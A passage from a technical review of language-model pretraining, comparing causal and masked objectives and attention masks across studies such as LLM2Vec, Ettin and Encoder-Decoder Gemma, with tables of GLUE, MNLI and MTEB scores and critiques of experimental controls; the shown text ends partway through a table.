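With the unidirectional mask throughout, MLM scored lower than CLM, by 0.9 points at the smallest size and 0.6 at the next. This contradicts the prediction that masked training produces better features under any mask. MLM has far fewer targets than CLM, which could hide a benefit. That is unlikely, because the unidirectional mixed variant predicts both next tokens and hidden ones, and it stayed within 0.4 points of CLM at all five sizes. In the T5 experiments, denoising had raised GLUE by 0.9 points under a unidirectional mask. Given both sets of results, masked training probably has close to no effect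 under a unidirectional mask.

Changing the attention mask while keeping MLM made a larger difference. Bidirectional MLM outscored unidirectional MLM by 1.7 points at 125 million weights and by 2.8 at 355 million.

It would be wrong to conclude that the mask does all the work. Here are the four relevant scores at 355 million weights, each from a model fine-tuned with the kind of mask it had in pretraining:

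| | Next-token prediction | MLM |
|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional attention | 85.8 | 85.2 |
| Bidirectional attention (only in the prefix for next-token prediction) | 86.2 | 88.0 |

Starting from CLM, changing only the attention mask raises the score by 0.4 points, changing only the objective lowers it by 0.6, and changing both raises it by 2.2. The gain attributed to each change therefore depends on which is made first. The prefix variant also only approximates CLM with bidirectional attention, because it makes predictions for only a little over half of each text on average.

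Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a model needs bidirectional context in pretraining to learn to use bidirectional attention well. The results in the table fit this conclusion. When a network fills the blank in "my ___ is hairy", it helps a lot if "my" and "is" can attend to each other. A prefix model can also attend forwards within the prefix, but its targets all come after the prefix, so attending forwards helps less with each prediction.

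Bidirectional MLM beat CLM by 0.8 points at the smallest size and by 2.1 to 2.4 points at the other four. Most of this lead came from two small tasks, RTE and MRPC. At 6.7 billion weights, bidirectional MLM led by 6.5 points on RTE and 5.1 on MRPC, but by an average of only 0.7 on the other four tasks. On MNLI, the lead was 1.9 points at 355 million weights and 1.1 at 6.7 billion. Each variant was pretrained only once at each size, so differences of half a point could be due to chance.

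### Infilling and next-token prediction

Artetxe and colleagues also tested the models on tasks closer to pretraining. For infilling, they hid one word in each document and had the model choose among 32 candidates. CLM cannot fill a blank directly, so they inserted each candidate and picked the one that made the whole text most probable. For next-token prediction, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

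| Variant | Infilling accuracy, 355M | Infilling accuracy, 6.7B | Perplexity, 355M | Perplexity, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 73.1 | 78.0 | 17.49 | 11.44 |
| Prefix | 72.8 | | 18.06 | |
| MLM, unidirectional | 73.4 | | | |
| MLM, bidirectional | 75.0 | 78.7 | | |
| Mixed, unidirectional | 72.8 | 77.9 | 18.19 | 12.03 |
| Mixed, prefix | 73.4 | 78.5 | 18.81 | 12.86 |

Bidirectional attention improves infilling even when the training objective stays the same, with a gain of 1.6 points for masked language modeling (MLM). But at the largest model size, causal language modeling (CLM) came within 0.7 points of bidirectional MLM. A left-to-right model can evidently score how well a word fits the text on both sides of it, though it must process the text once for each candidate word.

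CLM was the best at predicting next tokens, and its advantage over the mixed variants did not shrink as the models grew. When the models predicted only the last fifth of a document, using bidirectional attention on the prefix lowered the 355-million-parameter prefix model's perplexity from 16.05 to 15.88, which was still worse than CLM's 15.67. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the prefix model having fewer targets.

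### Why a new mask can hurt

The CLM rows of the fine-tuning table are a version of experiment (a). Removing the causal mask in fine-tuning lowered scores by 7.7 to 9.5 points, and adding one to bidirectional MLM models lowered theirs by 4.8 to 9.2 points.

The losses are weak evidence of which mask is better, because a switched model has weights trained for the old mask. During CLM pretraining, the attention scores from early tokens to later ones have no effect, so training does nothing to make them useful. Removing the mask makes them all take effect at once. In a four-token text, the first token had a weight of 1 on itself in every layer. If its four scores are equal, that weight falls to 0.25, and the other three quarters goes to tokens it could not attend to before. The next layer then receives vectors unlike those it was trained on.

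Experiment (a) therefore measures the benefit of two-sided attention minus the harm from the mismatch, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples may not be enough to remove that harm.

Unidirectional MLM is an exception, as its score changed by half a point or less when it received the bidirectional mask. This is probably because Artetxe and colleagues move each blank to the end of the text, which trains the network to use words with later position labels despite its unidirectional mask. The unidirectional mixed variant gets some of this training, and it lost only 2.7 to 4.1 points.

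### Gemma with the mask removed

Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from experiment (a) in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, which Google had pretrained with only a causal mask. They added a pooling step and a small classifier, then fine-tuned the models on GLUE with each mask, without continued pretraining.

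| Pooling | 2B, causal | 2B, bidirectional | 9B, causal | 9B, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | | 88.7 | | 90.4 |
| Mean | 84.5 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Learned attention weights | 86.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Last token | 88.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

The bidirectional mask gave a higher average with every pooling method tested under both masks. The size of the improvement, which the paper calls dramatic, depends on the pooling method. With mean pooling, it is 4.9 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. With last-token pooling, the natural choice for a causal model, it is half a point for both.

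Most of the drop in score from combining mean pooling with a causal mask occurs on RTE, where the 2B model scored 61.0 with mean pooling and 86.6 with the last token. RTE is a sentence-pair task, so many of the averaged vectors do not reflect the second sentence.

With last-token pooling, nearly all of the half-point gain comes from RTE and MRPC, the same two tasks that stood out in 2022. RTE scores rose by 2.2 points for the 2B model and 2.5 for the 9B model, which is six or seven of the task's 277 development examples. CoLA scores fell by 1.6 and 1.3 points. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a larger effect than changing the mask. It raised the bidirectional averages from 87.2 to 89.4 and from 89.6 to 90.9. Suganthan and colleagues chose the dropout rate using the bidirectional mask and applied it to both, so the causal models might have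 scored higher with a different rate.

In a comparison of T5 encoders and Gemma models, a T5 encoder with 1.5 billion weights, pretrained with bidirectional attention, averaged 90.1, slightly above the best 2B Gemma. The 9B Gemma reached 90.9, slightly above the 90.5 of a T5 encoder with 6.5 billion weights. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pretraining with a bidirectional mask.

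It is unclear why Gemma gained half a point from a switch that lowered the 2022 models' scores by eight or nine. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the 2022 model with 2.7 billion weights lost 9.5 points. Gemma 2 had far more pretraining text and a newer architecture. Either could make a network better able to adapt to a new mask, but neither paper tests this.

### LLM2Vec step by step

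If a model needs training to use a new mask, a little masked training before fine-tuning should help. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, do this as part of a method for turning unidirectional models into encoders:

1. **Remove the causal mask.** This step involves no training.
2. **Train on masked next-token prediction.** Hide some of the tokens and train the model to restore them, for 1,000 steps of 32 sequences.
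3. **Train on pairs of vectors.** Run each sentence through the model twice with different random dropout, and train the model to make the two resulting vectors similar to each other and different from those of other sentences. This contrastive step also takes 1,000 steps and needs no labels.

Step 2 differs from BERT's objective in one detail. The model predicts a hidden token from the vector at the position before it:

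$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p\big(x_i \mid h_{i-1}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}})\big)$$

Here $h_{i-1}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}})$ is the final vector at position $i-1$, computed from the text with the tokens in $\mathcal{M}$ hidden. In "my ___ is hairy", the model predicts "dog" from the vector for "my". CLM has already trained every position to predict the next token, so the existing output layer still works. Unlike in CLM, "my" can also attend to "is hairy".

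BehnamGhader and colleagues trained only small additional matrices and left the original weights fixed. Step 2 took 100 minutes on one GPU for a model with seven billion weights. The training text came from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably already seen, so they argue that the step teaches the models little beyond how to attend to later tokens.

Two tests measure the effect of each step without fine-tuning the models on any task. In the first, chunking, a linear classifier finds the phrases in a sentence from its word vectors. The second evaluates mean-pooled embeddings on 15 datasets from the MTEB embedding benchmark.

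| Model and test | Causal mask | Mask removed | Mask removed, then step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, chunking | 86.1 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, chunking | 88.2 | 78.2 | 91.6 |
| Mistral-7B, chunking | 87.5 | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, MTEB subset | 33.0 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MTEB subset | 45.8 | 38.2 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MTEB subset | 43.0 | 50.1 | 53.9 |

Removing the causal mask alone lowered the two LLaMA models' chunking scores by about ten points. After step 2, all three models scored three to five points higher on chunking than their causal versions. On the MTEB subset, the evidence from LLaMA-2-7B is weaker than it looks, because a weighted mean that favours later tokens raised the causal version's score to 47.9, almost equal to the 48.0 after step 2.

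Other kinds of training did not teach the LLaMA models to use the new mask as effectively as step 2 did. With the new mask and contrastive training but no step 2, LLaMA-2-7B scored 44.1 on the MTEB subset. The same contrastive training gave 53.6 with the causal mask, and 59.0 with the new mask after step 2.

The benefit was smaller after the models had trained on about 1.5 million labelled examples. Across four models, removing the mask and running step 2 raised the full MTEB average by 1.1 to 1.6 points over causal models with weighted-mean pooling.

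Mistral-7B is unusual because it gained seven points on the MTEB subset as soon as the causal mask was removed. BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through it with causal and with bidirectional attention, and found that its vectors barely changed in any layer, whereas those of the LLaMA models changed greatly. They speculate that Mistral's pretraining included some bidirectional attention, perhaps as a prefix language model. If so, Mistral is not a clean example of a causally pretrained model.

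The ablation doesn't include a control model that gets the same masked training but keeps its causal mask, so some of the gain could come from the training objective rather than from learning to use bidirectional attention. The objective is unlikely to explain much of the gain, though, given how short the training was and the 2022 results for unidirectional MLM.

### Removing the mask for classification and labelling

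Most GLUE-style studies fine-tune all the weights, but LLM2Vec did not. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning, on Gemma3 with 270 million weights and Qwen3 with 600 million. Its masked training was also much longer than LLM2Vec's, at 10 billion tokens.

When the causal mask was removed only in fine-tuning, both models improved at labelling tokens and at retrieval, but got worse on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and on Seahorse, which involves rating summaries. With masked training beforehand, both models improved on every task. Boizard and colleagues report that Gemma3 gained 0.8 points on XNLI and 9.0 on Seahorse, while Qwen3 gained 2.7 and 8.4. Contrastive training could not replace masked training here either, since on its own it lowered results on these two tasks.

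Learning to use the bidirectional mask seems to take only a modest change in the weights. When Boizard and colleagues continued the masked training to 30 billion tokens, the models began to lose other abilities. Gemma3's score on Arabic retrieval, for example, fell by 7 points. They then averaged the new weights with the original causal ones. An equal mixture worked best, recovering much of what the models had lost while keeping their ability to use both directions. Like LLM2Vec, however, they did not give a causal model the same extra training for comparison.

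Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter control in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*. They turned Gemma 2 into a model with a separate encoder and decoder, both starting from the original weights, and trained it further on up to 2 trillion tokens. In one run they left the encoder's mask causal. That model averaged 4.1 points lower than the bidirectional one on a set of generative benchmarks, and 4.7 points lower after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two models had the same objective and architecture, so the mask is the only evident cause. However, they do not report SuperGLUE scores for the causal version.

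They do report SuperGLUE scores for two objectives under the bidirectional mask. One predicts the second half of a text from the first half, and the other, UL2, mixes several denoising tasks.

| Size | Original causal model | Adapted, predicts the second half | Adapted, UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205M (per half) | 68.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| 780M (per half) | 70.7 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| 2B (per half) | 75.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
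| 9B (per half) | 82.5 | 91.4 | 91.8 |

The choice of objective changed scores by at most one point. The comparison was not quite fair, because training with the first objective also used a larger model's predictions and training with UL2 did not.

The mask can't be responsible for all of the large jump from the first column to the others. After instruction tuning, the original 2B model scored 86.2 while keeping its causal mask, and the adapted model trained in the same way scored 87.9. The gap shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7, which suggests that the pretrained causal model was a poor starting point for fine-tuning for reasons other than its mask.

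The evidence for removing the causal mask is stronger for tasks that label individual tokens. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (2023) removed the mask from LLaMA-2-7B only during fine-tuning, which improved named entity recognition results by up to 18% and also helped on several text classification tasks. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) removed the mask from only some of the layers and found that removing it from the top eight helped on many labelling tasks. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), a thesis, develops the same method. If the lower layers keep their causal mask, their outputs stay as they were in pretraining, so fewer layers have to adapt to unfamiliar input.

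Some researchers think the mismatch is a reason to keep the causal mask. *Causal2Vec* (2025) argues that removing it can compromise what a model learned in pretraining, and that many models do not benefit from the change. It notes that most methods that remove the mask rely on Mistral-7B, the one model in LLM2Vec's tests that tolerated the removal well. Causal2Vec instead uses a small bidirectional encoder to turn the text into a summary vector, which it places at the start of the causal model's input so that every later token can attend to it.

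Another option is to remove the mask gradually. *How Do Decoder-Only LLMs Perceive Users?* (2026), which concerns representations of users rather than GLUE tasks, describes a schedule for the weight $w_{ij}$ on a later token:

$$w_{ij}(t) = (1-\alpha_t)\,g_j + \alpha_t$$

$g_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strongly token $j$ affected the loss in a warm-up phase. As $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1, the weight moves from $g_j$ to 1, making the mask fully bidirectional. If $g_j = 0.6$, the weight is 0.8 when $\alpha_t = 0.5$. Because the weight changes gradually, the network can adjust to later tokens while it learns the task.

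### Which predictions held

None of the predictions in the table matched the results of experiment (a). On GLUE, the results ranged from a nine-point loss to a half-point gain, and the gains on token labelling were larger. Two-sided context can explain the labelling gains, since it should help most on those tasks. The losses come from the mismatch, so they are weak evidence against that explanation.

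The results of experiment (b) fit the mask-based explanations. Under the objective explanation, we would expect only a slight improvement, but 1,000 steps of masked training turned a ten-point loss on chunking into a gain of three or four points for the LLaMA models. That improvement is too large and too fast to come from a change in what the model knows about language. It is about what one would expect if the model already had useful features and was learning to combine them in both directions. None of these studies measured mutual information or effective dimensionality, so the results support those two explanations no more than they support two-sided context.

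Experiment (c) counts against the simple form of both main explanations. MLM brought little or no benefit under a unidirectional mask, which contradicts the training-objective explanation. Under a bidirectional mask, MLM outscored next-token prediction by 1.8 points in the 2022 models and by 2.1 to 3.7 in the T5 experiments, although the two-sided-context explanation predicts no difference. Most plausibly, the gains in classification come from bidirectional attention, and an objective with text on both sides of the target is an effective way to train it. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues' results suggest that other objectives can work nearly as well when the model starts from a strong causal one and trains for long enough.

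## Whether the gap survives larger models and longer training

In the 2023 rerun, BERT's lead over a left-to-right model grew between 200,000 and a million training steps. In 2025, two groups tested whether longer training would widen the gap further or close it, using matched models of up to a billion weights. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on about 100 billion tokens, and Weller and colleagues on up to 2 trillion. In both studies, bidirectional encoders scored higher on sentence classification at every size. The lead changed with size differently in the two studies, which also seem to disagree on whether a causal model can catch up through later masked training.

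### Results after 100 billion tokens

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues pretrained models with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion weights on the same sequence of educational English web pages. At each size, they trained one model using CLM with the causal mask and four using MLM with the bidirectional mask, hiding 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens. They trained another 23 models, 38 in total, to cover shorter runs and combinations of the two objectives. They fine-tuned on 12 datasets with six learning rates and five random seeds, which took more than 15,000 runs.

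These are the accuracies on three GLUE tasks, with 40% masking for MLM:

| Weights | Objective | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210M | MLM | 90.4 | 85.5 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| 210M | CLM | 90.0 | 83.8 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| 610M | MLM | 91.4 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 87.0 |
| 610M | CLM | 91.1 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| 1B | MLM | 92.9 | 87.4 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| 1B | CLM | 92.5 | 83.7 | 71.9 | 82.7 |

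MLM's average lead grows with model size, from 2.1 points to 3.4 and then 5.6. The lead also grows with size at each of the other three masking ratios.

All of the growth in the lead comes from the two sentence-pair tasks. On SST-2, a single-sentence task, the lead is 0.3 or 0.4 points at every size, while on MNLI it is 4.2, 7.1 and 12.5 points. If two-sided context explains the lead, the gap should be larger on pair tasks, but the 2023 rerun did not clearly show that pattern.

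As the models grow from 610 million to 1 billion parameters, about two thirds of the increase in the MNLI gap comes from a fall in the CLM score from 75.5 to 71.9. A larger model pretrained on the same text should not have worse features for judging entailment, so the fall suggests a problem in fine-tuning.

### The unfamiliar mask

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the bidirectional mask, so the CLM models switched masks without any masked training in between. The same switch lowered the scores of Artetxe and colleagues' 2022 models by about eight or nine points.

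They also had little time to adapt. Fine-tuning used at most 32,000 examples (1,000 steps of 32), about 8% of MNLI's training set. In those steps, a CLM model had to learn both the task and how to attend to later tokens. Its score therefore reflects the unfamiliar mask and possibly weaker features, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A control that fine-tuned the same CLM models with their original causal mask and classified from the last token would separate them, but the study doesn't include one. The closest evidence comes from a paper by Boizard and colleagues, four of whose five authors also worked on the 2025 study. In that paper, Gemma3 and Qwen3 models did better on XNLI when fine-tuned with the causal mask than when the mask was removed only for fine-tuning. The missing control would therefore probably have scored higher on MNLI than the CLM models in the table,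 though how much higher is unknown because Gemma3 and Qwen3 had far more pretraining.

Another comparison suggests that the handicap is large. Weller and colleagues' smallest unidirectional model, with 17 million weights, scores 77.6 on MNLI, almost six points more than the CLM model with a billion weights. The small model had 20 times as much pretraining text and probably longer fine-tuning, but its features are unlikely to be better than those of a model 60 times its size. The 12.5-point gap at a billion weights is therefore poor evidence of a difference in feature quality.

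Poor tuning is a less likely cause. CLM-pretrained models were less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate than MLM-pretrained ones, and each model's score comes from the learning rate that performed best on validation data.

### Differences between kinds of task

The other nine datasets cover named-entity tagging, extractive question answering and retrieval. These are averages over three datasets of each kind, again with 40% masking:

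| Kind of task | 210M, MLM | 210M, CLM | 610M, MLM | 610M, CLM | 1B, MLM | 1B, CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Named-entity tagging | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

There is almost no gap on named-entity tagging, although Devlin and colleagues expected left-to-right training to do the most harm on tasks that need a prediction for each token. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that recognising a name depends less on the surrounding text. "Barack Obama" is recognisable as a person in almost any sentence. The unfamiliar mask also does no visible harm here, perhaps because a model that needs little from later tokens can learn to ignore them.

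Question answering fits the original prediction much better, with average gaps of 10, 21 and 26 points at the three model sizes. But the averages exaggerate the growth because one of the three datasets is ReCoRD, in which the model fills a blank in a statement with an entity from a passage. The CLM models learned almost nothing on it and scored between 0.4 and 4.9, while the largest MLM model reached 56.0. On SQuAD alone, the gaps are 9.7, 8.3 and 9.4 points, close to the 10.1 points in the 2018 ablation.

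In retrieval, the gap narrows to 1.3 points at a billion parameters. Most of the remaining gap comes from MLDR, a long-document test where the MLM model leads by 4.1 points. On Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, the CLM model leads by 0.8 points.

The reported confidence intervals reflect variation between fine-tuning runs but not between pretraining runs. The billion-parameter MLM models average 68.4 on question answering with 20% masking, 62.0 with 30% and 70.3 with 40%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe a U-shaped effect of the masking ratio, but one unlucky pretraining run at 30% would produce the same pattern. Differences of about a point between their models therefore warrant caution.

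### Learning curves

The researchers also fine-tuned the 610-million-weight models from intermediate points in pretraining:

| Steps | Tokens (billions) | MLM, average of three GLUE tasks | CLM, average | MLM, MNLI | CLM, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| 2,000 | 4.7 | 68.2 | 73.6 | 49.4 | 60.5 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 56.9 | 66.8 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
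| 20,000 | 47 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| 40,000 | 95 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 75.3 |

Causal language modeling leads masked language modeling by six points after 5,000 training steps but has fallen behind by step 10,000. It falls behind at about the same point in question answering and somewhat later in retrieval. In named-entity tagging, causal modeling stays ahead throughout.

The number of predictions can explain much of CLM's early lead. With 40% of tokens hidden, the MLM model makes about 4.7 billion predictions in its first 5,000 steps, as many as the CLM model makes in 2,000. Their scores at those points are close, 72.5 for MLM and 73.6 for CLM. By 10,000 steps, the MLM model has made 9.5 billion predictions, fewer than the CLM model's 12 billion at 5,000 steps, yet it scores 2.8 points higher. After the earliest stage, each masked prediction seems to improve the model more than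 each next-token prediction does, at least as measured with bidirectional fine-tuning.

MLM's average lead then levels off and is 2.9 points at both 20,000 and 40,000 steps, though its lead on MNLI continues to grow. A final 2,000 steps with a falling learning rate bring the average lead to 3.4 points.

### CLM first, then MLM

Since CLM learns faster at first and MLM finishes higher, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried using them in sequence. Each of these 610-million-weight models trained for 42,000 steps in total:

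| CLM steps | MLM steps | Sentence classification | Named-entity tagging | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 87.00 | 92.21 | 62.77 | 79.55 |
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 87.85 | 93.07 | 67.77 | 79.88 |
| 21,000 | 21,000 | 87.58 | 92.89 | 59.51 | 79.67 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 87.06 | 92.92 | 61.41 | 79.79 |
| 42,000 | 0 | 83.58 | 92.69 | 42.09 | 76.20 |

Starting with 10,000 steps of CLM gives the best result in every column. Even a model trained with CLM for three quarters of its steps matches pure MLM in classification, so 10,000 MLM steps are enough to remove a gap of more than three points.

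The advantage of starting with CLM over pure MLM depends partly on the masking ratio. These models mask 40% of tokens, but with 20% masking, pure MLM scores 87.56 in classification and 65.00 in question answering. Starting with CLM beats that model by only 0.3 points in classification and 2.8 in question answering. Pure MLM with 20% masking is worse at retrieval, where it scores 77.0. Models that start with CLM are also less sensitive to the masking ratio, which saves some tuning.

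A second experiment began with finished CLM and MLM models and gave both the same additional MLM training:

| Extra MLM steps | Classification, began as MLM | Classification, began as CLM | MNLI, began as MLM | MNLI, began as CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 75.5 |
| 2,000 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| 12,000 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| 22,000 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 83.3 | 84.0 |

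After 22,000 extra steps, the model that began with CLM leads by 0.9 points in classification but is still a point behind in question answering. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that adapting an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

### Ettin, with up to 2 trillion tokens

Weller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a set of models called Ettin. Each of its six sizes pairs an encoder with a decoder (a unidirectional model) that has the same data, network dimensions and training schedule. The encoders use MLM with 30% of tokens hidden, falling to 15% in the last phase. The five smaller pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on about 667 billion because the group ran short of computing time.

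They then continued training every model with the other objective, for 50 billion tokens. The decoders learned masked next-token prediction, as in LLM2Vec, and the encoders learned CLM. These are the MNLI accuracies:

| Weights | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's lead | Decoder after masked training | Encoder after CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
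| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The gap on MNLI persists after 2 trillion training tokens, but it does not keep growing with model size. It peaks at 3.6 points and falls to 1.9 in the largest pair. The drop could be due to that pair's larger size, its shorter training or the limited room for improvement above 90% accuracy. Comparing errors proportionally adjusts for the limited room. The encoder makes 8% fewer errors than the decoder at 17 million weights, 26% fewer at 400 million and 19% fewer at a billion.

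Each encoder with at least 68 million weights also beats the decoder one size larger. For example, the 400-million-weight encoder scores 91.3, compared with 89.9 for the billion-weight decoder.

MNLI is the only GLUE task with published scores for the Ettin decoders, so the gap on small tasks such as RTE and CoLA is unknown. The paper also does not specify the attention mask or pooling method used to fine-tune the decoders. Their scores are close enough to the encoders' to suggest that fine-tuning kept the causal mask, or at least that a bidirectional mask did not lower their scores much.

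On generative tasks, such as completing a passage or answering trivia questions, the decoders lead by 1.3 points at 17 million weights and by 8.3 at a billion. The encoders have to generate text by filling in blanks at the end of the prompt, which they had little practice doing during masked language modeling.

Masked training changed the decoders' MNLI scores by only −0.9 to +0.5 points. After this training, the billion-weight decoder scored 2.3 points below the 400-million-weight encoder and 0.2 below the 150-million-weight one. A footnote indicates that this decoder's masked training was cut to a third, or about 17 billion tokens, so its result is not a fair test of training on the full 50 billion tokens. But the 400-million-weight decoder was trained on all 50 billion and still scored 3.7 points below the encoder of the same size.

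In contrast, on the retrieval benchmark MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, masked training closed at least 65% of the gap at every model size. At a billion weights, it raised the decoder from 41.70 to 43.24, just below the encoder's 43.35.

The encoders that switched to CLM lost accuracy on MNLI but, more surprisingly, still beat the original decoders at every size, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. If they used the causal mask in fine-tuning, as seems likely, bidirectional attention at that stage cannot be the reason, and something they learned in masked pretraining must have survived 50 billion tokens of next-token prediction. The high-quality text used in the extra training might also have helped, but the decoders' conversion used the same text and hardly improved them.

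### Why the two studies disagree about conversion

The studies differ in several ways that affect how well a converted decoder should do:

| | 610M models of the 100-billion-token study | Ettin |
|---|---|---|
| CLM pretraining | 100 billion tokens | 2 trillion (667 billion at 1B) |
| Masked training afterwards | 5, 28 or 52 billion tokens | 50 billion (about 17 billion at 1B) |
| Masked training as a share of pretraining | 5%, 29% or 52% | 2.5% |
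| Objective | MLM, 40% hidden | masked next-token prediction, 15% hidden |
| Masked predictions | 1.9, 11 or 21 billion | 7.5 billion (about 2.5 billion at 1B) |
| Compared with | an MLM model with equal extra training | an encoder with no extra training |
| GLUE tasks | SST-2, QQP, MNLI | MNLI |

Differences in the share of masked training explain part of the disagreement. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted a model by masked training on 5% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining, it was still 4.7 points behind on MNLI. It caught up only at 29%, more than ten times the share in Ettin.

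The baselines probably matter more. In the 100-billion-token study, the CLM model starts at 75.5 on MNLI, a score lowered by the unfamiliar bidirectional mask. Masked training teaches it to use that mask, so much of the rise to 83.1 may be recovery of accuracy lost in the switch. If the Ettin decoders kept the causal mask in fine-tuning, they had no such loss to recover. Boizard and colleagues report intermediate gains of up to 2.7 points on XNLI over a causal baseline.

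The mask cannot explain why the converted model eventually passes the MLM model by 0.9 points, because by then both have trained for a long time with bidirectional attention. Weller and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from short pretraining. In their view, CLM's more numerous targets put it ahead at 100 billion tokens, but by 2 trillion the encoder has had time to catch up. The learning curves fit this account, since CLM's early lead did fade. If they are right, the benefit of starting with CLM should disappear in long runs. Testing that would require training a decoder with CLM on trillions of tokens, followed by masked training of comparable length, which neither study does.

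### A CLM phase for a finished encoder

The order of the objectives can matter even after an encoder has finished pretraining. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, to medical text. They switched each encoder to the causal mask and next-token prediction for 10 to 50 billion tokens, then returned it to MLM for a tenth as many. The comparison models used MLM throughout, with the same text and computation. These are average F1 scores on 8 French and 11 English medical tasks:

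| Encoder | Tokens in the main phase | MLM throughout | With the CLM phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150M | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350M | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150M | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150M | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350M | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The CLM phase helped in every case, but by less than a point in English. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the larger French gains to pretraining data. ModernCamemBERT was pretrained without biomedical sources, whereas the scientific literature in ModernBERT's data probably included some, so the French model had more to learn. Most of the French gain came from document classification. The two French entity-tagging tasks changed by half a point or less, and the objective also made little difference to tagging in the 2025 study.

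To find where the benefit arises, the researchers froze parts of the smaller French model during the CLM phase. Freezing the first eight of its 22 layers lowered the average from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the score with MLM throughout. Freezing the next seven instead lowered it only to 61.2. The gain therefore depends on changes that CLM makes in the lowest layers. These changes persisted through the return to MLM, even when that phase was as long as the CLM phase. The proposed reason is that CLM has a target at every position, while the MLM baseline had targets at 30% of them. The researchers did not test this by raising the masking ratio.

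They also tried the reverse on a decoder. They removed the causal mask from Gemma 3 (270 million weights), trained it with MLM for 10 billion tokens, then returned it to CLM for 1 billion. To measure the lasting effect of switching objectives, they compared the vectors that two networks compute for the same texts, on a scale from 0% (identical structure) to 100% (no structure in common). The difference was 26% for Gemma and 67% for the larger French encoder after its CLM phase.

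This might mean that CLM has a more lasting effect than MLM. It might also mean that CLM, which has a target at every token, better overwrites the effects of earlier training. Touchent and de la Clergerie call the comparison exploratory because the models also differ in family and language. The raw percentages are also hard to interpret, since two copies of the smaller French encoder, both trained with MLM throughout, differed by 50% when only the random seed changed. Their paper reports no task scores for Gemma, so this control provides no evidence about classification. The Ettin encoders that kept an advantage on MNLI after 50 billion tokens of CLM are better evidence that masked pretraining can have a lasting benefit.

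### From 10 billion to 8.8 trillion tokens

A matched comparison from November 2026 puts the encoder ahead even in very short training. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, pretrained encoders and decoders with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, on about 10 and 20 billion tokens of Japanese or English. They then trained all of them with the bidirectional mask to produce sentence vectors, and tested the vectors on five kinds of task:

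| Language and size | Encoder | Matched decoder | Decoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.07 | 57.13 | 62.81 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.51 | 61.50 | 66.36 |
| English, 0.5B | 53.66 | 52.12 | 56.54 |
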